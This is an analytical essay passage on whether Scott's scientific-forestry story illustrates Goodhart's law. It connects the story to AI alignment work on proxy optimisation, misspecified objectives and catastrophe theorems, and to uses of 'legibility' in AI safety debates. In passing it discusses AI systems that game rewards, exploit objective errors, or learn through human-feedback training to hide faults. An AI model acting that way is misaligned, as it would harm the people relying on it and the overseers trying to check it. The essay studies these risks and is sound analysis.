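Calling the forest a Goodhart case therefore changes the remedy. If the foresters' mistake was using a bad proxy, they needed a better one, such as a yield figure that subtracted the loss of soil fertility. That might have protected the treasury's income in the second rotation, but it would not have helped a villager who wanted pasture. If the plantation had stayed profitable for longer, he would probably have gone without pasture for longer.

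### Goodhart's law before the forest

Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone tries to use it for control. For example, a central bank might notice that prices tend to rise after one kind of bank deposit grows, and limit those deposits. Banks and their customers then move the money into another kind of account, and growth in the limited deposits no longer predicts prices.

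Goodhart's law is usually worded as saying that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *The Organization Blind to Itself*, a chapter of an online book about things that are hard to verify, credits this wording to Marilyn Strathern rather than Goodhart. She was writing about audits of British universities in 1997. The same chapter traces similar complaints about performance measures back to 1956. This literature dealt with offices, schools and banks long before anyone applied it to forestry.

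LessWrong users were already discussing Goodhart's law when Rao retold the forest story in July 2010. Two months earlier, in a post subtitled "The Perils of Optimization by Proxy in Social Systems", one of them had asked whether Google was "paperclipping" the web, a reference to a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns everything into them.

### Manheim connects legibility to the law

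Manheim published three essays on Rao's blog, Ribbonfarm, in 2016. In the first, *Go Corporate or Go Home*, he asked why start-ups turn into bureaucracies. A founder with five employees can keep the whole company in her head. This becomes impossible as the company grows, because the number of possible patterns of working relationships increases so quickly. By Manheim's count, it reaches the quadrillions with only 15 people. A management hierarchy keeps a large company understandable. If every manager has ten subordinates, a thousand people are only three steps below the chief executive. The hierarchy also makes the company less flexible.

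He wrote that once maps "dictate the territory", the result is the "Authoritarian High-Modernist Recipe for Failure", borrowing the heading Rao gave his seven steps. But he partly disagreed, because he thought imposing structure on a business was probably a good idea, whatever it did to a society. One reader called the essay a companion to the site's "blockbuster" legibility article, and another called it the addendum that Scott's book would need if anyone updated it.

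Manheim brought in Goodhart's law in June 2016 with *Goodhart's Law and Why Measurement is Hard*, published on Ribbonfarm. He argued that measures hide the problems of a complex system without removing them. He called this "related to imposed legibility" and said he wanted to explain how in more detail than the "recipe for failure" did.

His explanation starts with lost information. Describing how four goods are divided among three people takes eight numbers, since the third person gets whatever is left. An economist may reduce all eight to a single figure for social welfare, and many different divisions will then look the same.

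A metric can also predict an outcome without causing it. Grades in one statistics course predict grades in the next because both partly reflect how much the student has learned. If the first teacher gives everyone higher marks, the students won't know any more statistics and won't do any better in the second course.

People then mistake the measure for the thing they wanted. Schools use test scores because they care about learning, but a teacher whose job is to raise scores can do it without teaching pupils more. Manheim's example is a teacher who tells pupils to plug each multiple-choice answer into the equation until one works, which gets them the right answer without knowing how to solve the problem.

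Manheim concluded that "imposing legibility on complexity ruins the metrics". This is the earliest dated text found that explicitly ties legibility to Goodhart's law. His examples were schools, bond ratings, bank reserves and Facebook, not forests. He was much more favorable to measurement than most people who tell the forest story. He thought the world had generally improved wherever metrics spread, and that nobody could manage a complex system without them.

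By the third essay, Ribbonfarm's *Overpowered Metrics Eat Underspecified Goals* (September 2016), he had moved further from Rao. His best example is his own use of Twitter. When he posted links to his work, adding a picture of an interesting quotation greatly increased "engagement". He then looked at the figures more closely and saw that engagement had risen because people were clicking on the picture to read it instead of following the link, so fewer of them were reading his work.

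He argued that failures of this kind happen in organizations because a regulator has to work with a simplified model of the system, and people who understand the model can exploit what it leaves out. For example, employees learn how the company calculates bonuses, and drug companies learn the minimum required to get a drug approved. The forest would have been an awkward example for this part of the argument, because spruce trees don't learn the rules and exploit them.

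### Influence or only a shared venue?

Rao clearly influenced Manheim's use of legibility. Manheim quoted Rao's heading in March and set out to improve on the recipe in June. The word was also common on the blog by then. The 2014 guest post *Consensual Hells* had a "legibility tradeoff" in its subtitle, and Manheim wrote of a "flexibility/legibility tradeoff".

Manheim's interest in Goodhart's law had other origins. At the end of the September essay, he thanked Abram Demski, who later wrote about the law on LessWrong, for starting him on this line of thought. A couple of years earlier, Demski had pointed him to a paper on the control theory theorem that a regulator can control a system optimally only if it contains a model of that system. Manheim also told a commenter that his ideas came in many ways from statistics.

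Manheim brought Goodhart's law to Ribbonfarm and combined it with an idea Rao had made popular there. The forest story had appeared on the same blog six years earlier, but Manheim didn't tell it in any of his three essays.

### The taxonomy and the joint paper

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organization, posted *Goodhart Taxonomy* on LessWrong on 30 December 2017. He proposed that Goodhart's law covers at least four mechanisms, which he called regressional, causal, extremal and adversarial. Roughly, a proxy can fail by chance, because of a mistake about causes, at extreme values, or because someone games it.

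Manheim then helped Garrabrant turn the post into a paper, which Garrabrant announced on LessWrong on 14 March 2018. MIRI's *New paper* (2018) followed on 27 March. The same day, Manheim posted on LessWrong about what the non-adversarial kinds of Goodhart's law meant for AI risk. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes the failure as using a helpful metric so much that further optimisation is "ineffective or harmful". Manheim and Garrabrant were still revising the paper in February 2019.

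Both the post and the paper start from Goodhart's sentence about statistical regularities. Neither uses Scott, legibility or a forest to define the law.

The paper also did more than formalize the Ribbonfarm essays. Those essays were largely about the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law, in which people learn a metric and exploit it. In a reply to a later LessWrong post, *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"*, Manheim said that he and Garrabrant had been very clear that this kind was less well understood than the others and needed more work. Garrabrant had proposed the four categories on LessWrong before the two wrote the paper. Manheim had read Rao's essay and co-wrote the paper, but nothing suggests that he carried the forest example from one to the other.

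### The first descriptions of the forest as a metric

*The Illegible Margin* (Pearson, 2017) came out on 1 February, six weeks before Alexander's review. After about a thousand words on German forestry, Pearson writes that the forest shows the problem with "applying a simple process" to a complex system "in order to optimize a single metric". The essay is the earliest dated text found that describes the forest this way, though a blog comment could easily have done so first.

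He credits Rao with much of the thinking and with getting him to read the book. After reading it, he restored several details that Rao had left out, including the degraded state of the old woods, the success of the first crop and the century that passed before the damage became clear. He also added teenagers escaping from their parents to the people who used the forest. His "single metric" is Scott's one number in business terms, written as a ratio, timber revenue per year.

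Pearson's main contribution was to apply the forest example to companies. He argues that managers also apply simple processes to complicated systems to raise one figure. In his invented example, an oil company's chief executive launches an advertising campaign just before oil prices rise for unrelated reasons. The board sees the profits and gives him a raise. He then reorganizes the whole company and leaves for a better job before it collapses. Pearson also describes Goodhart's law, without naming it, when he notes that authors compete to get on the New York Times bestseller list because it is a visible sign of success, whereas nobody can easily measure how much a book changed its readers.

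He overstates what happened to the forest. He writes that the planners eventually realized they had made the system "worse", but a poor second crop alone doesn't show that. He also uses *Waldsterben* (which he misspells) for the general result. Within a week, a commenter had extended his reading to another subject, comparing the forest to the use of gross domestic product as a measure of a nation's wellbeing.

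Kelly Sutton's blog post *Seeing Like a State* quotes a tweet from June 2017, so it is later than Pearson's essay. Sutton read Scott's book after hearing three speakers independently mention it at Deconstruct, a conference for programmers. The post compares the forest to clickbait and treats both as "over-optimization for a single metric", but it doesn't name Goodhart's law either.

Sutton adds that everyone who had engineered the forests was dead before anyone observed the failure, a point Pearson doesn't make. But Sutton also says that yields rose for the "first few harvests". In Scott's account the success lasted only one rotation, so the mistake makes the method look much more durable than Scott claimed.

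The post's Tanzanian example fits Goodhart's law more easily than its forest example does. The government judged local officials by how many people they moved into planned villages, not by how well the villages did. The officials moved as many people as they could, and some villages ended up strung along highways, in places farmers would not have chosen. People changed their behaviour to meet a target, and the target stopped measuring what the government wanted.

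*The Organization Blind to Itself* comes closest to fully stating the link between the forest story and Goodhart's law, but it has no date, so it doesn't show who made the link first. The chapter tells the forest story in a section on legibility. The next section, on Goodhart's law, opens with "The urge toward legibility most often ends in a metric."

In that argument, *G* is the true goal and *P* is the proxy. The action that maximizes *P* may not maximize *G*, even if the two usually rise together. Suppose an hour of mathematics raises a pupil's test score by 3 points and an hour of test technique raises it by 5. A teacher whose pay depends on scores will teach technique, although the pupil learns no mathematics from it.

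Even here, the chapter's example of Goodhart's law is Wells Fargo, not the forest. The American bank set its staff targets for selling extra accounts to existing customers. Employees secretly opened about 2 million accounts that customers hadn't asked for, an estimate that later rose to about 3.5 million. The bank paid a $185 million fine and dismissed more than 5,000 people. Its case shows what can happen when an organization rewards a count. The chapter uses the forest to explain why an organization wants things to be countable, which is sensible because that point doesn't require the foresters to have gamed anything.

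### The shoe factory instead of the forest

The LessWrong and EA Forum pages on Goodhart's law explain it without the forest story. LessWrong's page, last edited in July 2026, uses the Soviet shoe factory. The EA Forum's page uses a university that promotes researchers for the number of papers they publish, which leads the researchers to split one paper into three incomplete ones. That page lists only Garrabrant's post and a Wikipedia article as further reading.

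LessWrong's list of posts tagged with Goodhart's law has well over a hundred entries, from February 2009 to September 2026. Their titles mention World of Warcraft, cricket, religion, online advertising and a school that gamed its statistics, but none mentions a forest, James Scott or legibility. This is weak evidence, since a post can discuss a forest without naming it in the title. Still, at least one title would probably mention the forest if it were the community's standard example of the law.

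The tiny shoes also take only one sentence to explain, while the forest's failure doesn't make sense until the reader knows about rotations and soil. An editor who wanted a quick illustration could have passed over the forest without doubting the example.

Most LessWrong members probably learned about the forest from Alexander's review, which introduced it as a story about states. Members who already knew Goodhart's law could then make the connection themselves. That would explain why it is so hard to find the first text that names both, and it also means that few people had to argue that the forest was a good example.

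## Does the forest case fit Goodhart's law?

The forest case partly fits Goodhart's law, depending on what the foresters were trying to achieve. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a case in which optimisation breaks the statistical link between a proxy and a goal "which the optimizer intends". Anyone who applies the law to the forest therefore has to name the goal and the proxy, and show that pursuing the proxy broke the link, not just that the plan turned out badly.

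At least three things could be the proxy in the forest case. Timber revenue could stand in for everything people wanted from the forest, the growth of the first crop for the growth of later ones, and the foresters' tables for the amount of wood in the trees.

### Timber revenue and the villagers

Most people who call the forest a Goodhart case mean that timber revenue left out the pasture, the herbs and the wildlife. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape language models, describes the general form of this mistake, in which the true reward is the training reward plus a missing part. If two actions earn the same training reward but one does better on the missing part, a system that picks the other can get a perfect score in training and still fall short of the true goal. Similarly, two planting plans might bring in equal revenue while only one leaves the villagers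 a strip of pasture, and a forester who counts only revenue has no reason to prefer that plan.

But the true goal has to belong to someone, and the villagers wanted pasture while the treasury wanted money. Scott writes in his main text that officials typically ignored the villagers' uses of the forest, apart from poaching, and adds in an endnote that states tried to control or stamp out whatever interfered with their management. By Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, the treasury suffered no Goodhart effect when the villagers lost their grazing, because it had never meant to protect grazing. The omission is a Goodhart failure only for someone who thinks the forest should have served everybody, a reasonable view that the foresters didn't hold.

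### The first crop and the later ones

The treasury could also have harmed itself. Hartig wanted the greatest possible constant volume of wood, but no forester could wait 160 years to see whether a species would supply it. The best evidence available was how well the first crop grew. If the second crop grew worse, early growth was a poor proxy for the lasting growth that the foresters themselves wanted.

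*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows how much damage a small, related error can do. Its example works roughly as follows, with invented numbers. An agent receives a reward of 1,000 for reaching a goal, but must then spend about 10,000 steps elsewhere before it can try again, so it averages about 0.1 per step. The designer mistakenly adds a reward of 50 for each step the agent spends at a staging point, which is useful only for reaching the goal. An agent that maximises its average reward will then stay at the staging point forever. The forest case is only loosely similar, because the first harvest was useful in its own right, and the treasury kept the money from the timber whatever happened afterwards.

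The foresters may simply have made a bad forecast, which can happen even when nobody is trying to maximise the thing being forecast. Goodhart's law applies only if pursuing early growth made it a worse guide to later crops. This could plausibly have happened if Scott is right that the first spruces lived off fertility stored by the old forest. Foresters who selected trees for early growth would then tend to choose the ones that used up the store fastest. The more strictly they selected, the less reliably early growth would predict how well the next crop would grow.

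### Why the tables are a different case

The foresters also remade the forest to match their tables of standard trees, which made the tables more accurate. This resembles Goodhart's law because people changed the world to suit a number, but under Goodhart's law the number would have become less accurate.

As an invented example, a table might list 2 cubic metres of wood for a tree of a certain size. Trees of that size might contain anywhere from 1.4 to 2.6 cubic metres in a mixed wood, but 1.9 to 2.1 in an even plantation. A forester who counts the trees and multiplies by 2 will usually get a more accurate total in the plantation. Goodhart's law predicts that acting on a measure makes it less accurate, but growing trees in even plantations made this measure more accurate.

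The forest had become legible, meaning that an official who never visited it could tell from his office what it contained. Scott makes the same point about taxation in *Seeing Like a State*: official categories "transformed the reality they presumed to observe", though never completely. The forest case also differs from cheating, because the foresters' tables described wood that was really there. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example of cheating, a teacher changes the pupils' grades, which raises the measure without teaching anyone anything.

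But foresters also used the tables to forecast growth. If spruce made the soil poorer, a table that assumed constant soil would overestimate the second crop. The same table could then give a better estimate of the wood standing today but a worse forecast of the wood in eighty years, and only the forecast could be a case of Goodhart's law.

### The four variants

Garrabrant's four mechanisms are easiest to test on the link between early growth and lasting growth, since the foresters cared about both.

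In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so whoever picks the highest proxy value also tends to pick a large error. *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives the example of basketball, where height helps, but a random seven-foot man in his twenties would probably be worse than the best player, who is 6 feet 3 inches. In the forest, the first crop's growth would be its lasting growth plus a temporary boost from stored fertility. The fastest-growing species probably got a large boost, so its second crop was likely to grow more slowly.

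The regressional variant fits the forest case reasonably well, but it isn't much of a warning. Garrabrant calls it by far the most benign variant and says that someone who faces only this problem should still choose the option with the highest proxy value. The foresters would then have been right to plant spruce and wrong only about how much wood it would keep producing. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that the regressional variant isn't Goodhart's law at all.

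The extremal variant occurs when a proxy works over the ordinary range and fails outside it. Height helps in basketball, for example, but the tallest man on record, Robert Wadlow, was 8 feet 11 inches and needed leg braces to walk. Manheim and Garrabrant attribute such failures either to fitting too simple a model to a narrow range of cases or to a system that behaves differently beyond some point. A wind gauge, for instance, may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for.

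Pest outbreaks fit the extremal variant well. A few spruces scattered among oaks support few of the insects that specialise in spruce, while a forest of only spruce can support an epidemic. The soil damage fits less well. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on AI systems that are part of the world they act on, links extremal failures to a sharp change in behaviour as a system scales up. But the decline Plochmann described took about a century to show clearly.

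For the extremal variant, Garrabrant suggests choosing an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it leads to unfamiliar conditions. One method, quantilisation, picks at random from the top fraction of the options. A forester could rank a hundred planting plans by expected timber and pick one of the best ten at random. This would help if the ten included some mixed stands, but not if all ten were pure spruce.

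The causal variant is probably the best match. In this variant, someone raises the proxy in a way that doesn't advance the goal, like a person who notices that basketball players are tall and takes up basketball to grow taller. Manheim and Garrabrant give an example closer to the forest, in which a planner chooses a windmill site for its wind speed, then builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. The foresters similarly relied on soil that their own trees changed.

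Garrabrant also suggests testing for the causal variant by checking whether the problem disappears when you search for high proxy values instead of producing them. A forester who looks through old woods for the fastest-growing stands will often find good soil, which should support the next generation of trees too, while one who gets faster growth by switching to spruce learns much less about the soil. The match depends on Plochmann's account of the roots and humus, and fails if litter raking or something else caused the decline.

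The adversarial variant needs someone with a different goal who exploits the proxy, such as an aspiring professional basketball player who lies about their height. Garrabrant considers this the main mechanism behind the original law, which described how banks and depositors moved their money to avoid a control. Spruce trees have no goals. The peasants who poached firewood did, but they didn't tamper with the measurements. The usual forest story therefore lacks this adversarial mechanism, although people cite it to illustrate the law.

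### Neat rows and forest guards

Scott does describe a second proxy, which people could game. Inspectors judged a forest guard by the neat rows and tidy ground in his section. They presumably wanted a productive forest, but they couldn't see the soil's condition during an inspection. The guard could please them by hauling away branches and underbrush that, on Scott's account, the soil needed, so a tidy section could be less healthy than an untidy one.

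Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a cobra effect, in which someone in charge rewards people according to a measure and they raise the measure without serving its purpose. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras until people started breeding cobras for the money.

The guards fit this pattern better than the trees do, but the evidence is weak. Scott gives no example of a guard who neglected his trees to keep the ground tidy. The management plan also called for clearing the underbrush, so a guard who cleared it may only have been following orders. If so, the mistake was in the orders rather than in how the guards responded to inspection. A convincing case would need records showing that guards cleared more than the plan required because inspectors liked it, and that the timber suffered.

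### How big a loss would count as failure?

A second spruce crop can yield less than the first and still yield more than the mixed forest that spruce replaced, depending on the size of the drop. Suppose a mixed stand yields 5 units of timber a year, while spruce yields 8 in its first rotation and 6 in its second, a drop of 25 per cent. The 25 per cent is the middle of Plochmann's range, and the other numbers are invented.

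| | Mixed stand | Spruce |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly yield, first rotation | 5 | 8 |
| Yearly yield, second rotation | 5 | 6 |
| Total over two 80-year rotations | 800 | 1,120 |

The second spruce crop still produces a fifth more timber than the mixed stand. It would produce less only if its yield dropped from 8 units to below 5, a loss of more than 37.5 per cent. Plochmann's full range of losses, 20 to 30 per cent, would leave it at 5.6 to 6.4 units.

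If every later crop also lost a quarter, the third would yield 4.5 units a year and fall behind the mixed stand. The cumulative yield from spruce would stay ahead until the fifth rotation, more than three centuries after the first planting. But Plochmann's figure doesn't imply such a steady decline, because he gave it for two or three generations together.

More generally, after a 25 per cent loss, spruce falls behind only if the mixed stand yields more than three quarters as much as the first spruce crop. If the mixed stand yielded 7 units instead of 5, the same second crop of 6 would be a clear failure. The answer also depends on which mixed stand we compare it with. The ruined woods of the 1760s would be easy to beat, but a well-managed mixed forest, which the foresters might have grown instead, would be a harder and fairer comparison. Neither the retellings nor Scott gives a yield for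 either, so we can't tell from them whether the foresters' pursuit of timber left them with less of it.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a measure as the goal plus a discrepancy, and the law's strength depends on how that discrepancy is distributed. If it follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), Goodhart's law is very weak. The highest scores exaggerate how good the results are, but pursuing the measure doesn't backfire. If extreme discrepancies are common enough compared with extreme values of the goal, the law is strong, and among the top scores a higher score goes with a worse result.

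The forest has too few cases for these statistics, but the comparison is still useful. Suppose spruce is expected to yield 8 but yields 6. If a mixed stand yields 5, spruce is still the better choice for timber, roughly as under the weak law. If the mixed stand yields 7, spruce has the better first crop but the worse second crop, as under the strong law. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise cautions that Goodhart mechanisms don't make every proxy harmful, and the effect depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment.

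Counting what the villagers get from the forest changes the totals again. Suppose the mixed stand that yields 5 units of timber also gives them pasture and herbs worth 2 units a year, and the spruce gives them nothing. The mixed stand is then worth 7, against 8 for the first spruce crop and 6 for the second. During the first rotation, the treasury gains 3 and the villagers lose 2, so the total value rises by 1.

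### A theorem about what the objective leaves out

An older result in AI theory deals with this kind of omission. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked when it is harmful to optimise an objective that covers only some of the things a person cares about. In their model, a person gives a robot an objective and the robot changes the world to suit it. They assume that:

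- The person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each.
- Resources are limited, and more of any attribute uses up more of them.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The objective mentions only some of the attributes, and the robot pushes it as high as it can go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by reducing that attribute a little and spending the freed resources on something in the objective, so the state wouldn't be final.

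They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content online. Its total value is the sum of four attributes, which are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the attributes may add up to at most 100, so if all four stand at 5, the total is 20. Suppose the system maximizes only the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and the other two attributes can't fall below zero. It will raise the first two to about 7.1 each and reduce the others to zero. The sum it maximizes rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total value falls from 20 to 14.1.

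In that example the loss stops once the missing attributes reach zero. The second theorem covers losses without such a limit, and it needs two further conditions. One is compactness, which here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The other is that at least one missing attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, the robot will eventually push the person's utility down to any level, however low. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that without compactness this is not guaranteed.

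The forest meets some of these assumptions. The timber figure left out things people valued, and land under dense spruce couldn't also be good pasture. The direction of the change matches the first theorem, since foresters gained timber while villagers lost grazing and medicines.

Other assumptions also fail in the forest case. Storms, hills and trespassing neighbours kept the foresters from ever pushing timber to its maximum. Pasture could only fall to zero, so the loss from that alone was limited. The villagers' health could have fallen much further, but Scott has no evidence that it did. In the model, one person values everything and writes the objective, but in the forest the treasury chose the objective and the villagers valued what it left out. The forest therefore illustrates the first theorem fairly well but gives little support to the second.

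Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proposed two remedies. In one, the robot keeps every attribute missing from its score unchanged, so any gain in the score is a real gain for the person. A forester could have followed this rule for pasture by planting spruce only where nobody grazed animals. The rule would have been much harder to follow for soil fertility, because he would first have had to know that spruce might reduce it.

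Their other remedy is to let the person revise the objective at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement if the robot doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the person to react. Spruce grows slowly, but the model also assumes that the person can see the current state of everything that matters. A forester who reviewed his objective every ten years would have seen several good reports while the soil got poorer.

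### What newer work adds

The theorem covers only objectives that ignore something entirely. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) report Neth's objection that objectives which respond to everything people value, but in an oversimplified way, also deserve study. They give a condition under which such an objective can still lead to catastrophe. A forester who added pasture and soil to his accounts could likewise go wrong if he gave them the wrong weights.

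Another model in the same paper shows that a small error in a system's objective can be enough to cause disaster. The system controls two railway switches, which can be set in four ways. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last one makes two trains crash. The system assigns the same values to the first three but assigns 1 to the crash. It would pass any test that tolerated disagreement on a quarter of the settings, and then crash the trains. The example shows that a dangerous objective can pass such a test, not that one usually will. It also assumes that the system can find and choose the worst setting, whereas the foresters arrived at spruce through trial and profit.

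Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, studied a very capable system with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes. They calculated a minimum amount of information about its designer's preferences that the objective must contain to be safe. This minimum can be enormous because any particular safe outcome may be unreachable, so the designer has to identify a great many alternatives. Their main theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives the system no information about any other. They relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes together, but leave a fuller treatment to later work.

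They also proved a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. Even when the designer can convey very little information, there is some objective that, if optimised to a limited degree, does better on average than the starting point. This fits the worked example, in which foresters with a crude measure and limited control still get more timber than before, but it doesn't imply that moderate pursuit of any proxy is safe.

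In Marklund and colleagues' model, the danger comes from "extraordinary competence", because the system understands its environment and pursues the wrong objective. The foresters' objective of a constant supply of wood, by contrast, was close to what the treasury wanted, but they were mistaken about the soil. Foresters who understood the soil better could have protected the treasury's timber while following the same rule.

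## Which AI safety arguments use the story or its idea of legibility?

AI safety writers seem to have borrowed Scott's term "legibility" much more readily than his forestry story. Some credit him when they call something legible, while others use the word without indicating where it came from. Other arguments about AI resemble the forestry story but don't rely on it or on the term.

People who tell the story are often writing about something other than AI safety. *Tree Thinking*, an essay in Places Journal, cites Scott's account of Prussia and Saxony to criticise technology companies' tree-mapping tools, which can reduce a forest to a store of timber or carbon. A LessWrong post, *James C Scott Seeing Like a State*, brings up the Prussian plantation in a defence of planning and makes no argument about AI.

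### Arguments that are easy to check

*Epistemic Legibility* (2022), by a blogger called Elizabeth who checks the claims in nonfiction books, draws most clearly on Scott. She uses "legible" in what she calls the James C. Scott sense, but treats legibility as a virtue. An argument is legible if readers can easily check it and disagree with it. A legible argument can still be wrong. As an example, she makes up a figure for English GDP in 1700 by banging on her keyboard, and gives it a named method and a reference to tax records. The figure is almost certainly false, but a critic could show why, whereas the sentence "Historically, England was rich" is too vague to check.

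Her case for legibility is mostly that it makes a critic's work easier. If someone says they believe Y because of X, a critic can argue about X. Without a stated reason, the critic has to imagine and answer every possible one, and may still miss the real one. Critics therefore tend to avoid vague arguments and attack clear ones, which penalises people for being clear.

Elizabeth chose Scott's word partly as a warning, because pressure to make a process legible can remove valuable parts that are hard to see. She still thought most discussions were not legible enough. The idea came largely from her attempt to check one of Scott's later books, *Against the Grain*, about early states. He labelled his sources and claims so carefully that she expected this to be easy. But when she looked up his date for the first walled, territorial state, she found a walled city 3,000 years older. She couldn't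 tell whether this contradicted him, because he hadn't defined "state" in the preface, the introduction or the first three chapters.

She takes the word "legibility" from Scott, along with a caution about its drawbacks. The forestry story is not evidence for her claim, because the treasury made the forest legible in order to manage it, while the writers she describes open their own arguments to criticism.

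### Judgment that nobody can explain

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, replied to her that June in *Limits to Legibility* (Kulveit, 2022). He agreed that society would benefit from more transparent reasoning, but doubted that people who already try hard to reason well should aim for much more of it. His main example is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. Part of it searches through possible continuations, which a person can follow as sequences of board positions. The most important part of its reasoning can't be shown this way. It is a neural network that rates how promising a position looks, based on experience of a huge number of games, and it is extremely difficult to trace a rating back to particular games.

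Kulveit thinks human experts are similar. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Much of an expert's skill is judgment trained by experience, which the expert cannot inspect.
2. When someone demands reasons, a separate mental process makes up plausible ones after the fact.
3. The other person refutes those reasons, although the conclusion never rested on them.
4. The expert may then drop a sound conclusion because of a weak argument.

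Kulveit wants people to describe where a judgment came from even when they can't explain it. For example, an adviser might sense that someone shouldn't take up the productivity system Getting Things Done. When pressed for reasons, the adviser cites some research from Twitter, hears that the studies are weak, and gives in. Kulveit would prefer the adviser to say that the feeling probably comes from meeting about a hundred people on courses, and that similar feelings have been right more than half the time.

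Kulveit then applies this to AI safety, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, have both thought about for more than a decade. He says that they often disagree because their taste in weighing arguments differs. He compares a newcomer to a Go novice who watches two grandmasters disagree about a position. The grandmasters can't settle it by playing each other, because in this case they are on the same side.

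A commenter on *Limits to Legibility* pointed out a weakness in this comparison. Go grandmasters have won and lost many games, so other people can check their record, and they have had many chances to correct their instincts. Nobody can test an instinct about AI safety that way. In reply, someone suggested looking at a person's past research and at whether they were among the first to make good arguments about AI. That is reasonable evidence that someone thinks well, but much weaker evidence that their forecasts will come true. Another user, ofer, defended pressing people for reasons when a wish for status or power might be influencing their judgment.

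The trained judgment Kulveit describes is close to Scott's metis. The forestry example supports the commenter's point, since a forester could spend a whole career among spruces without seeing a second crop.

### Solving the problems that leaders can see

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work on cryptography, applied the word "legible" to AI risks themselves in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). He calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it, and he expects them not to deploy an AI system, or allow anyone else to, while such a problem looks unsolved. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy the system without solving it.

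If that is right, solving a legible problem can make things worse. Suppose a company will release a system once it has solved every problem its leaders can see. The visible problem will take four years to solve and a hidden one will take seven (the numbers are invented), so the company releases the system three years too early. If extra researchers solve the visible problem in two years, the release comes five years too early. But if someone convinces the leaders that the hidden problem is real, they wait seven years. Dai concludes that making a hidden problem highly legible is "almost as good as solving it". He compares work on legible problems to research that makes AI more capable, since both bring the release forward.

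The argument occurred to him while he was wondering why he felt bad that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field. He decided that his real wish was for more people to work on the problems that others couldn't see.

Readers asked for examples. The legible problems he named included AI systems that help terrorists build bioweapons or announce a wish to exterminate humanity. Illegible problems are harder to illustrate, because most people will think that an example of one isn't a real problem, but a few days later he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes people's tendency to neglect risks while trying to do good, and the need for AI systems to be competent at philosophy before anyone relies on them for safety research. He ends by hoping that future AI advisers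 might understand these problems even if people don't. But that depends on the advisers being good at philosophy, which is one of the unsolved problems on the list.

Several people replied that leaders would deploy a dangerous system even if they could see the danger. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the AI company xAI about a week after the "MechaHitler" scandal over its chatbot, Grok. Dai answered that his argument still works if it refers to problems that would stop a release rather than "legible" problems. This change keeps the argument valid but narrows it. If hardly any problem would stop a release, solving most problems doesn't bring the release forward, so the criticism doesn't apply to most safety work.

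Dai himself mentions another objection, which he credits to Christiano, that work on a visible problem may teach researchers what they need to know to solve a hidden one. In the invented example, suppose that solving the visible problem in two years also reduces the time needed for the hidden one from seven years to three. The release then comes one year too early instead of three, so the work on the visible problem has helped. Whether Dai is right therefore depends heavily on how much the two kinds of work overlap, which can't be determined from his general argument.

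Another commenter worried less about false confidence than about methods that make hidden problems worse, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. Such training could plausibly reward a model for hiding a fault as well as for correcting it. A more sceptical reader suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and that the post might draw scarce researchers away from urgent work.

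Others said the argument wasn't new, and one traced its core to a 2023 talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. They also pointed out that whether a problem is legible depends on who is considering it. For instance, some readers find it obvious that humanity could gradually lose power to AI systems, while others think the worry disappears once researchers can align or control those systems.

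Dai's post doesn't mention Scott, but the forest illustrates its argument better than most others. Spruce relieved a wood shortage that officials could see, and that success helped the method spread before the damage to the soil became obvious. The case also shows a limit of Dai's remedy. The remedy needs someone who already understands the hidden problem well enough to explain it, and in Scott's account nobody did.

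### Who is reading, and what for

AI researchers also use "legible" in a more technical sense, to describe reasoning or output that a person or a checking program can follow. A model that writes out each line of a calculation is more legible than one that gives only the answer, because a checker can find the line where a mistake occurs. Kulveit's description of AlphaGo's search is close to this sense.

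| Use of the word | What is legible | Who reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Scott | A forest or a population | The state |
| Weyl | The experts' plans | The public |
| *Epistemic Legibility* | An argument | Its critics |
| Kulveit | A person's or program's reasoning | Whoever asks for reasons |
| Dai | A danger | Leaders who decide whether to deploy |
| Technical AI research | A model's reasoning or output | A person or a checking program |

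In Scott's sense, legibility gives power over people or things to whoever can read them. The premodern state lacked much of this power because, as he writes in *Seeing Like a State*, it was "partially blind" and knew very little about its subjects' wealth, land or identity. Readable AI also gives the reader power, but here the reader is a person trying to keep control of a system that may become more capable than its makers. A villager's good reasons to be hard to count are not reasons to want an AI system whose workings nobody can follow, so Scott's warning about officials is not an argument against making models readable.

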